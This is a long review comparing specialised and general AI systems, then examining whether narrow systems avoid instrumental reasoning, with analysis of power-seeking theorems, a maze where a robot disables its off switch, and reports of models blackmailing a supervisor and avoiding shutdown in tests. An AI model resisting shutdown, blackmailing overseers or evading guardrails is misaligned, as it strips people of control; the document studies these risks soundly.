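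Hanneke and Xu's proof requires at least n^(nβ/(1−β)) tasks, where n is the number of examples per task and β is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for noisier problems. If β is one half and there are ten examples per task, that means 10 billion tasks. They leave open whether a learner could succeed with far fewer. The theorems therefore don't rule out that a developer with a thousand data sets would benefit from them, but they do show that nobody can promise a benefit from the data alone, and that knowing which sources are relevant can help more than having additional sources. A developer who builds a system for one task often has such knowledge. For instance, a biologist knows that the sequences of related proteins, unlike pictures of laundry, are useful for predicting a protein's shape.

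### Getting a narrow system out of a general one

When broad training helps, a developer can first train a general model and then turn it into a narrow product. One way is pruning, or removing parts of a network and then training it a little more to repair the damage. Another is distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one.

Pruning would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. To test whether it does, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of parity puzzles, each with three simple tasks and one composite task. They then removed the neurons that mattered least to one composite task, as many as they could while brief retraining still restored performance on that task. The pruned networks could often still partly do the other composite task. How much the two skills overlapped depended heavily on the random numbers a network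 started from.

Pruning worked better after an extra stage of training, in which the network practised only the wanted task under a penalty that pushed all the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero together. Pruning could then remove more neurons without losing the wanted task, and in the illustrated network, the ability to do the unwanted task didn't return at any level of pruning.

They compared pruning with distillation and training from scratch on more realistic tasks. In one experiment, the networks had to recognise handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy. Pruning a general digit recogniser produced smaller networks from less data than the other methods, and only pruning could reliably get below 25 neurons. In another experiment, they made a small language model for Python code by pruning Llama-3.2-1B, a general model with about a billion parameters, and retraining it on Python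 files. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned model predicted code substantially better than a model trained from scratch or one distilled from a larger Llama model. They call this finding tentative because they didn't fully tune each method's settings.

This comparison counts only the data used after Llama was trained, so it doesn't show that the general route takes less data overall. But a company that can download a general model for free doesn't need to supply the original training data.

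Michaud and colleagues found that removing random parts of Llama worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python, once they had retrained the model for long enough. Llama doesn't seem to store its knowledge of Python in a separate part that a developer could cut out. The experiment is good evidence that pruning saves resources, but it gives no evidence that pruning narrows a model's knowledge, because the researchers didn't test what else the pruned model could do. That model may still contain a good deal of knowledge about medicine or chemistry.

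A developer can also specialise a general model temporarily for each query. In test-time training, the system finds training examples similar to the query, trains briefly on them, answers, and discards the changes. This is close to what Vapnik recommended, because the learner concentrates on the current query. Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet in *Specialization after Generalization* (2025). For each photograph, they took the 50 most similar training photographs and retrained only the network's last layer, which turns the representation into a category. Accuracy rose from 78.3% to 79.4%. On handwritten digits it rose from 98.6% to 99.0%, which removed almost a third of the errors.

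The system had already trained on all of these photographs, so they added no new information. Hübotter and colleagues think the improvement comes from the network's limited capacity. Their image network describes each photograph with 512 numbers, but there are far more than 512 useful concepts, so it has to use the same numbers for several concepts at once. A last layer used for every photograph has to be a compromise among those concepts. A group of 50 similar photographs involved about 180 of the concepts the researchers had identified, and about 40 were enough to classify the photographs. The gain was smaller in larger models, which have more capacity, and the same was true of language models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

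Specialising makes performance worse on other inputs. When Hübotter and colleagues tested ten of the specialised last layers for digits on the whole test set, average accuracy was only 36%. For ImageNet the drop was small, from 78.3% to 77.0%. The system as a whole remains general, because only the last layer is specialised, for one answer at a time, and the rest of the network stays the same. The system also has to keep its training examples so that it can look up similar ones.

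Choosing the examples well can reduce how many are needed. *Active Few-Shot Fine-Tuning* (Hübotter, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) considers an image classifier that must adapt to the surroundings of a phone's owner, whose photographs are unlabelled. The method selects the labelled images that are most informative about those photographs and avoids redundant ones. In the paper's experiments, it needed fewer examples than random selection or a search for the closest matches. Its information about relevance, which Hanneke and Kpotufe showed can be essential, comes from the unlabelled photographs and the general model's learned representation.

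These methods all need a general model, or at least a broader one, to build the narrow product. Some narrow systems don't. AlphaFold's developers trained it on proteins from the start, and parity networks need only a few related puzzles. But where a task depends on language or broad everyday knowledge, the cheapest way to build a narrow product may be to start with a general model. Customers would then see only narrow services, while the supplier kept a general system and had a reason to keep improving it. A rule that restricted only what companies sell would leave that system in place.

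## Do specialised systems match general ones in practice?

Theory can't settle whether a specialised or a general system will be better at a given task, because training on other tasks can help or hurt performance. In practice, general models have overtaken purpose-built systems in programming and mathematics, while protein structure prediction and weather forecasting still rely mainly on specialised programs.

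### Competitive programming

The most informative comparison is among OpenAI's own systems. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compares o1, a general model trained to reason at length before it answers, with its successor, o3, and with o1-ioi, a version of o1 that it tuned for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

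To make o1-ioi, engineers trained o1 further on hard programming problems and designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, along with a set of test inputs. The procedure grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on every test, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest parts.

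This specialisation raised o1's rating on CodeForces, a website that rates competitors by their contest results, from 1673 to 2214, above 98% of human competitors. The extra training brought the rating to 1807, rejecting programs that failed the public tests brought it to 2092, and the rest of the procedure added the last 122 points. But o3 reached 2724 without the hand-designed procedure, a lead of 510 points. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a competitor with that lead should finish ahead about 95% of the time.

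At the IOI itself, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, near the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal, so it had written many good programs that the procedure failed to pick out. OpenAI later gave o3 the same six problems and the same limit of 50, and it scored 396. The engineers had it write about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. During training, o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself, often by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its answers with those of a faster one.

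These results don't show that general systems beat specialised ones. OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power than o1, and the version that took the IOI test had also learned from newer data. o1-ioi also had broad knowledge, because it was built from o1. Comparing o1 with o1-ioi favours specialisation, since tuning and a good procedure added 541 points to the same starting model. OpenAI didn't report how much they would have added to o3.

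Hand-designed procedures can still make up for a weaker model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used one with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. Like OpenAI's procedure, theirs generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked them. With it, the model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems.

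### Mathematics

In 2024 the leading systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) were specialised. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two of them. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. It trained on millions of problems, learning from each proof that passed. AlphaGeometry 2 solves only geometry problems, and combines a language model with a program that deduces the consequences of known facts.

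AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but some of the others took up to three days, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours. People also had to translate the problems into formal language first. The systems depended partly on general models, as Google DeepMind had tuned its general model, Gemini, to translate about a million practice problems for AlphaProof.

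A year later, two general models scored 35 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. One was a version of Gemini, but its developers had prepared it for the contest. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it had additional training on theorem proving, a collection of good solutions to consult, and general hints about IMO problems.

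The other model was OpenAI's, which had no tools or internet access. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), team member Alex Wei says that OpenAI wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics. His colleague Sheryl Hsu adds that letting the model think for hours brought surprisingly large gains. Willison quotes another OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, who contrasts the model with earlier systems for Go and poker, each of which took researchers years and could do little else.

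By 2026 the contest could no longer rank the systems. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that four models got full marks when the investor Deedy Das gave them that year's problems. Three came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and the fourth came from Axiom Math, a start-up focused on mathematics.

Harder tests of formal proof can still show differences between specialised and general systems. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) presents a specialised system that learned to write Lean proofs through large-scale reinforcement learning. It solved 87.9% of PutnamBench, a set of problems from an undergraduate competition, according to *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). The latter paper tests Claude Opus 4.5, a general model with no special training for the task, in a simple loop of up to 50 rounds. It reports that this agent far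 outperforms specialised provers that don't work in a loop, and describes its scores as comparable to those of the most complex provers.

The first of these comparisons changes two things at once, because the specialists lacked both the general model and the loop. A comparison with Hilbert, a system that pairs a specialised prover with Gemini (*LEAP*, 2026), is more useful. The simple agent did about as well as Hilbert on PutnamBench when each had a single attempt, while processing about a hundredth as much text. At least on this test, adding a specialist to a general model wasn't necessary.

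General models have since solved open research problems. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For almost 80 years, mathematicians had believed that arrangements based on a square grid gave essentially the most such pairs. The model found arrangements that gave more, using ideas from algebraic number theory, a field with no obvious connection to the problem. OpenAI says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics or set it up to search through proof strategies.

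Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general model released in September, made progress on old problems in fields from coding theory to cryptography. In October OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a stronger form of Riemann's 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

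That proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) points out that so far nobody has had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, whereas several without one have failed. Lean's proof checker is itself a narrow program that uses only the rules of logic and the definitions people give it. So in mathematics, people can now trust a proof found by a general system because a specialised one has checked it.

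### Proteins, weather and drugs

General systems have made less progress with protein structures. The Claude models in Shanehsazzadeh's design campaigns left structure prediction to specialised programs. Claude Fable 5.2 labelled local structure unaided, but that is a much easier task than placing every atom. The best evidence that the gap is closing is Lu and Bau's chat model, which rivals some dedicated predictors. It needed training on protein structures, because a general model's knowledge of biology from ordinary text wasn't enough.

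In weather forecasting, the important comparison has been between specialised AI and physics simulations. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, trained GraphCast on 39 years of reconstructed weather records. GraphCast uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict its state six hours ahead, and repeats this until it has a ten-day forecast. It beat the leading European simulation on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a forecast in less than a minute on a single chip. This shows how accurate and fast a narrow system can be, but GraphCast wasn't compared with a general AI model, so the result can't show whether one trained on the same records would do worse.

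Drug design is harder to judge because clinical trials take years. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. Phase 3 trials are the large studies that regulators usually require before approval. Insilico had used specialised AI tools to choose the protein to target and design the molecule. If the trial succeeds, it will show that specialised tools can contribute to a useful medicine, but not that they are better than general models, since no general model was given the same task.

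### Custom models for office work

Finance provides an early example of a general model outperforming a custom one. In 2023 the data company Bloomberg built BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, taking about half its training text from financial documents. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, by Li, Chan and colleagues, compared BloombergGPT's published scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-4. On a test of conversational questions about financial reports, which often require arithmetic, GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%.

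But an older and much simpler program beat both BloombergGPT and GPT-4 at picking out the names of people and organisations in financial agreements. The program, which was trained on similar agreements, scored 83 out of 100, while BloombergGPT scored 61 and GPT-4 scored 57. Finding names doesn't require reasoning about accounts, and a modest number of labelled examples can teach a system what counts as a name.

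*LoRA Land* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern on a larger scale. The study took ten small open models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and tuned a separate copy of each model for each of 31 tasks. The 310 tuned models scored 10 points higher than GPT-4 on average, and 34 points higher than the same models before tuning. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the general models of 2026 may well have closed this gap. On an easy task, though, a better general model can beat the specialist only slightly, and the specialist is cheaper to run.

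The tuned models may have kept much of their general knowledge, so only the name-finding program is narrow in the way the safety argument for narrow AI requires.

### The bitter lesson

People often explain the success of general models by citing *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, methods that make good use of growing computing power have beaten methods that depend on human knowledge of the subject. In chess, most researchers tried to build in an understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed a similar course twenty years later, though its programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained facts about words and the human vocal tract, and a similar shift happened in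 computer vision.

The winning systems in Sutton's examples were specialised. The 1997 chess machine, for instance, could only play chess. Their methods, search or learning, were general, and researchers could apply them to one subject after another. The examples therefore don't show that general systems will replace specialised ones.

Goldfeder and colleagues use this distinction to reconcile Sutton's lesson with their case for specialisation. They agree that hand-built knowledge becomes less useful as computing power grows. In their view, developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a good structure predictor, but the predictor will still benefit from working only on proteins.

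o1-ioi used both domain focus and hand-built knowledge. Extra practice on programming problems, which was the domain focus, added 134 points to its CodeForces rating, while the hand-built procedure for choosing submissions added 407. Sutton observes that hand-built knowledge always helps in the short term but is eventually overtaken by larger-scale learning, which describes well how o3 came to do without the procedure. Goldfeder and colleagues would expect the much smaller gain from practice to be the one that lasts, but o3's victory didn't test that.

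They are right that Sutton's essay doesn't refute them, but they offer little evidence that focus remains valuable. Their main example is AlphaFold, which they don't compare with a general model trained on the same data. AlphaFold also makes it hard to separate the benefit of focus from that of knowledge, because its designers built in facts of geometry. If learning can replace those facts, as Sutton would predict, then some of AlphaFold's early advantage came from hand-built knowledge.

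### Generality or scale?

Michaud and colleagues observe that the most capable AI systems in almost any domain are general, and that most domain-specific models are general models with extra tuning. This could be because breadth improves performance, or because companies spend far more on general models. Most comparisons between specialised and general systems don't show which explanation is right, because the general system was also newer or larger.

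| Comparison | What stayed the same | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| o1 and o1-ioi on CodeForces | Starting model, contests | o1-ioi had extra training and a hand-built procedure |
| o1-ioi and o3 at IOI 2024 | Problems, limit of 50 submissions | o3 had more training compute and newer data |
| AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2, and Gemini Deep Think | Developer, type of contest | Problems, time allowed, a year of progress |
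| Claude Opus 4.5 and specialised provers | Test problems | Size and cost of the models, use of a loop |
| Small parity networks with and without the simple tasks | Network design, limit on examples | Only the mix of training tasks |

The last row, from the parity puzzles of Michaud and colleagues, comes closest to a controlled experiment. Only networks that were also trained on the simple tasks learned the composite one, and higher spending can't explain that difference, but the puzzles are artificial.

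Shared structure probably explains some of the success in mathematics. The proof about points in the plane needed ideas from number theory, which a system trained only on geometry wouldn't have had. But a system trained on all of mathematics could have had them without knowing anything about medicine or politics. The proof is therefore evidence for breadth within mathematics, but it doesn't show whether being able to write letters as well gives a model any advantage.

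A computer can check a Lean proof or run a program against tests, so developers can use reinforcement learning on a huge scale. This helps explain why AI has improved so quickly in mathematics and programming. But clear scoring alone doesn't explain why AlphaProof, a specialised system, fell behind general models, because it learned from the same kind of automatic check. Researchers can also score predictions of protein structures and weather clearly, by comparing them with laboratory measurements or the next day's weather, and both fields still rely mainly on specialised systems.

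The supply of data fits the pattern better. Mathematics, programming and finance exist largely as text and code, which general language models already learn from. The main data about proteins and the atmosphere are long tables of coordinates and measurements, which developers have to choose to train on. If this explanation is right, specialists should lose their lead whenever developers train a general model on the same data at a large enough scale. Lu and Bau's chat model is an early sign of that for proteins. One project can't show whether this approach is also cheaper than training a specialist, which matters a lot for weather, where a small program already produces a forecast in under a minute.

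To test whether general models lead because of their breadth or their larger budgets, a developer could train several models of the same size with the same total computing budget. One would learn only from mathematics, while the others would devote a half or a tenth of their training to it. If the mathematics-only model proved the most theorems, the current lead of general models would be due to their larger budgets, and equally well-funded specialists could catch up. If a mixed model won, breadth itself would be helping. This experiment would be extremely expensive at the scale of the best models. Until someone runs it, advocates of narrow AI can reasonably say that nobody has fairly tested specialists in mathematics or programming, but they can't point to one that has kept up without a general model inside it.

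## Does a system without a general world model avoid instrumental reasoning?

Even where specialised systems perform worse than general ones, people might prefer them if they were safer. The main reason to expect them to be safer is premise 3, that instrumental reasoning does not arise without a general world model. If the premise is true, a narrow system will never try to avoid being switched off or to gather extra resources, because it will never work out that doing so would help it.

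### Chess robots, coffee and paperclips

The classic examples of dangerous instrumental reasoning involve very narrow goals. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have drives to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteract them. The first example in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot that cares only about playing chess. It can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. *Scientific American* makes the same point with a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee.

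Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. According to the thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. An agent that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi could always use more computers. Even an agent that only wanted to make 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources to check that it had made 32, if doing so had no downside for it.

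So a system with one simple task can still fit the argument, and offering few services is no protection in itself. The argument does need four other things:

1. The system has a goal about later outcomes.
2. Its actions can affect those outcomes.
3. Planning or training selects its actions by their results.
4. It has the means to take the intermediate step, such as a way to reach its own off switch.

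Von Wendt is probably right that AlphaFold will never seek power, but the main reason is that it has no goal about later outcomes, not that it lacks a general world model. Its training rewarded it for matching known protein structures, regardless of what anybody did with its predictions. That would still be true if AlphaFold had also learned about laboratories and the people in them.

A chess program has a goal about later outcomes and selects moves by their results. It may give up a knight to capture a queen three moves later. This is instrumental reasoning by a program that represents only the board, so premise 3 is false as it stands. The program can't interfere with its power supply because it can only make legal chess moves.

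*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, uses this fact against Omohundro. It argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the moves and positions its designers let it search, so more computing power would never lead it to tactics in the outside world. But the post accepts that a program with a wider choice of actions could find such tactics, and says nobody should be surprised if a military drone that can kill is taught chess and then kills its opponent. Omohundro assumes a system with some ability to model the future effects of its actions, so the two positions are closer than they look. An ordinary chess program is harmless because it can only make chess moves, and a different argument would be needed to show that a chess robot with arms and an internet connection is safe.

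### A robot that disables its off switch

A small example shows how little knowledge such a robot would need. Suppose a maze has five squares. Four form a corridor, with the robot at one end and the exit at the other, three steps away. Halfway along, the operators switch the robot off half the time, which ends the run. The fifth square, next to the start, has a lever that disables the off switch. The robot gets one point for reaching the exit, and the point loses 5% of its value with every step (a discount factor of 0.95).

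If the robot goes straight to the exit, it arrives after three steps, but only half the time. This route is worth

0.5 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.43.

If it first steps onto the lever's square and back again, it arrives after five steps and nobody can stop it. That is worth

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

A planning program that compares the two will choose the lever. Its model needs at most eleven situations: the robot can be on any of five squares with the off switch working or disabled, or it can be stopped. The model does not represent people, what a robot is, or what the switch is for. In the program's calculations, the lever is a square that changes a probability from one half to one. A system therefore does not need a general world model even to avoid shutdown, the behaviour that safety researchers worry about most.

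The incentive to pull the lever can be weak, though. If the operators stopped the robot only 10% of the time, the direct route would be worth 0.772 and the detour 0.774, so even a tiny penalty for pulling the lever would make the direct route better. At the original chance of being stopped, the robot would also choose the direct route if its discount factor were below about 0.71, because two extra steps would reduce its expected reward more than the risk of being stopped. An agent that optimizes only its next action, like the myopic agents in *General agents contain world models*, would have no incentive to pull the lever.

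*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that covers many such cases. Thornley makes six assumptions about an agent's preferences and how it plans, for example that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown if it expects to do better by staying on, and will try to cause it if it expects to do better by being off. The agent has to predict the results of its options, but none of the assumptions requires it to know anything about the wider world.

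One assumption is that the agent gives no weight to whether it has tampered with the switch, only to what follows. A designer can try to make this false by penalizing tampering. If the robot lost 0.4 points for pulling the lever, the detour would be worth only 0.39, and the robot would go straight to the exit. Narrowness is an advantage here because the maze has only one lever, so one penalty is enough. A robot that can move freely around an office might cut a cable, lock a door or talk somebody out of pressing the switch, and nobody could list every method in advance.

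### Learning the same trick without a model

The robot can also learn to use the lever without planning. Suppose it makes 200 practice runs and happens to visit the lever first in half of them. Those runs earn about 0.77 on average, and the others about 0.43. A training method that strengthens whatever tends to come before a reward will make the robot more likely to visit the lever, even though it never predicts what the lever does.

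*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) presents a set of very small environments for studying safety problems. In one, an agent can be interrupted on its way to a goal unless it presses a button that disables the interruption. Training by reward alone can produce an agent that presses the button. Such an agent may not be reasoning, since it doesn't choose the button by predicting its effect, but its operators still lose control of it.

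*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) showed that some training methods can learn what each action would be worth if nobody intervened. In the maze, a robot trained this way would ignore the chance of being stopped, so it would value the direct route at 0.86 and treat the lever as a waste of two steps. This protection comes from the training method and doesn't depend on how much the robot knows.

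An intermediate aim can become a goal in itself. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent whose only environment was a simple game, where it learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests, because it had learned to pursue the means instead of the end.

An important limit of trial and error is that the agent has to stumble on a trick before training can reinforce it. An agent choosing at random among four moves will make a particular sequence of two moves about once in 16 attempts, and a particular sequence of ten about once in a million. An agent's incompetence can protect people for the same reason. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give the example of DQN, an early game-learning program that never got out of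 the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so no reward for something in another room could have made it go there.

Broad knowledge removes this limit and makes more routes available, because a system that already knows how the world works can find a long route on its first attempt. In a test that Thorstad recounts, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. To think of this plan, Claude had to understand marriage, reputation and what people will do to keep a secret, but it didn't need to have been rewarded in training for blackmail in that office. A system that knew only about mazes could not have found the plan.

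Premise 3 is therefore more plausible in a weaker form. A narrow system can learn to avoid shutdown if its domain contains a way to do so, but it is much less likely to find a way its designers never thought of.

### Do most goals favour staying on?

The robot in the maze had a goal that made the lever useful. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) considers all the ways of assigning rewards to the states of an environment to find out how common such goals are.

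They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s and a discount γ, the formula is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from s if it acts as well as possible, and R(s) is the reward it gets for starting there. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down is stuck in one state, so its power is 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3. With nine such states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

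The main theorems concern "most" reward functions, where "most" is counted over all the ways to shuffle a given assignment of rewards among states. In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the player can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and these endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. Dying is best in two of the six possible orders, and staying alive is best in the other four. If there were 999 ways to end up alive, dying would be best in only one of every thousand shuffles.

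Turner and colleagues prove that the option leading to more possible outcomes never loses this kind of vote, whatever assignment of rewards one starts with. The theorem requires an environment with finitely many states and an agent that can see which state it is in and acts optimally. The larger set of outcomes must also contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that relabelling some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. The result about avoiding shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

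Turner and Tadepalli later showed that the agent needn't be optimal, as long as its decisions are retargetable. This means that changing some setting, such as which outcome gets the highest reward, can switch its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. Even a program that picks an ending at random will usually keep Pac-Man alive, since he survives in most of them. A program that always goes towards the ghost isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

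Turner and Tadepalli expect useful general agents to be especially retargetable, because people want to direct them to many different tasks. But they explain that retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the agent it produces, so narrow agents could seek power too. For example, a company might use one training method to make a thousand narrow robots, each with a different reward. No robot can change its task, but the training method is retargetable, and most of the robots could end up resisting shutdown if they were competent enough and had the means.

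### What the critics dispute

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow supposes that an agent's goals are chosen at random and finds three biases. Such an agent will tend to prefer options that leave less to chance, that keep its desires unchanged and that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology. Something may be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting. Most people could do more with a billion dollars, but few try to become billionaires. Gallow also points out that stopping to develop advanced technology would only delay an agent whose sole goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible.

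Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the bias towards unchanged desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power, and the strongest is that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An artificial agent might likewise have several goals, some of which might count against seizing power.

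Thorstad also objects to the method of counting shuffled rewards. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and the rest of the environment has three, then entering Dreamland is optimal in 97% of the shuffles. If the counting argument is sound, designers could remove the danger by giving agents a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that all 97 states are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do, and the fact that shutdown is only one state is weak evidence that they will avoid it.

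This is a good objection to using the theorems as forecasts. Developers don't choose rewards at random, and an agent's behaviour depends on the goals it has, not on those it might have had. The objection doesn't affect the robot in the maze, though, because its designers know its reward and can see, without counting possible goals, that pulling the lever increases it. One can often check this directly for a narrow system with a known reward, and the theorems matter mainly when nobody knows what goal a system has learned.

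Other philosophers have defended parts of the convergence thesis. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves that power is useful for most goals under more general conditions than Turner and colleagues assumed. But often neither of two options gives clearly more power than the other, and then the result predicts nothing. It is more informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which few narrow systems would have. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow that human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, so the argument doesn't need an assumption about random goals. It concedes that the size of this disadvantage is an open question. The two versions of the maze show why the size matters, since the lever was worth 0.34 points in one and 0.002 in the other.

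The objection about multiple goals raises a problem for advocates of narrow AI. Thorstad expects advanced systems to avoid terrible means partly because language models understand a good deal about morality. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours for research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. The planner in the five-square maze can't reject a plan for such reasons, because its model contains no people. Leaving people out of the model limits the harm a system can plan, but it also prevents the system from recognising harm, so its designers have to supply every restriction themselves.

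### Broad knowledge without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors propose Scientist AI, a system meant to have knowledge but no goals. One part produces theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

One proposed use is as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before a robot acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and it blocks the action if the probability is too high. In the maze, the guardrail would estimate a 100% probability that the operators will be unable to stop the robot once it has stepped onto the lever's square, so it would block the move. To do the same in a real office, it would need to know about cables, locked doors and persuasion. That knowledge would also make an agent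 more dangerous, so a broad world model can help people control a system or help a system evade control.

As the paper acknowledges, though, a user can still build an agent from the predictor's answers. Suppose the user asks how likely the robot is to reach the exit if it goes straight there, and how likely if it visits the lever first. The correct answers are 50% and 100%. If the user always carries out the option with the higher probability, the robot will disable its off switch, even though the predictor has no goals and answered both questions correctly. A loop outside the predictor, which could be a few lines of code, now selects actions by their results. The Scientist AI is therefore safe only if its owners control who can query it and what those people do with the answers.

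A predictor could also acquire something like a goal from its training. Suppose it publishes forecasts about a bank and later gets a score for accuracy. If it forecasts failure, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. If it forecasts survival, the bank survives 80% of the time. Training for accuracy will then favour the forecast that ruins the bank, because it selects forecasts by outcomes that the forecasts themselves affect. Designers can avoid this by scoring the predictor only on events that its forecasts couldn't have influenced, such as those in old records.

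### Can a system with frozen weights carry out a plan?

Some advocates of narrow AI propose a different safeguard. Developers usually freeze a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before they release it. A frozen network can't store new memories in its weights. These advocates argue that it therefore can't carry out a plan with several steps, because it has no record of which steps it has completed.

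The robot in the maze shows the flaw in this argument. Its finished policy can be a fixed list with one move for each situation: if the off switch works and the robot is at the start, go to the lever, and if the switch is disabled, head for the exit. Following this list still produces a five-step plan. The robot only needs to see whether the switch is disabled. If it can't, it needs one bit of memory to record that it has pulled the lever. Without either, it might walk back and forth between the start and the lever forever, so the argument does hold for a system that can neither observe nor remember its progress.

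Few useful systems are like that. A chess program with frozen weights can carry out a long attack because the board always shows how far the attack has progressed. A language model can read its earlier steps in the conversation, and an agent built on one can also keep notes in files.

Freezing a system's weights makes it somewhat safer, because it can't acquire new skills through further training and so stays closer to the version its developers tested. But it can still combine its existing skills in new ways and pick up instructions and facts from text it reads. Developers who want to prevent a system from making long plans would do better to limit how much it can remember between steps and which actions it can take.

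### What general agents have done

Experiments with language models give some evidence on these arguments. In the clearest test of shutdown avoidance, which Thorstad examines in detail, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new problem. Partway through, the models were told that using the command again would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and went on to answer more problems between 88% and 95% of the time.

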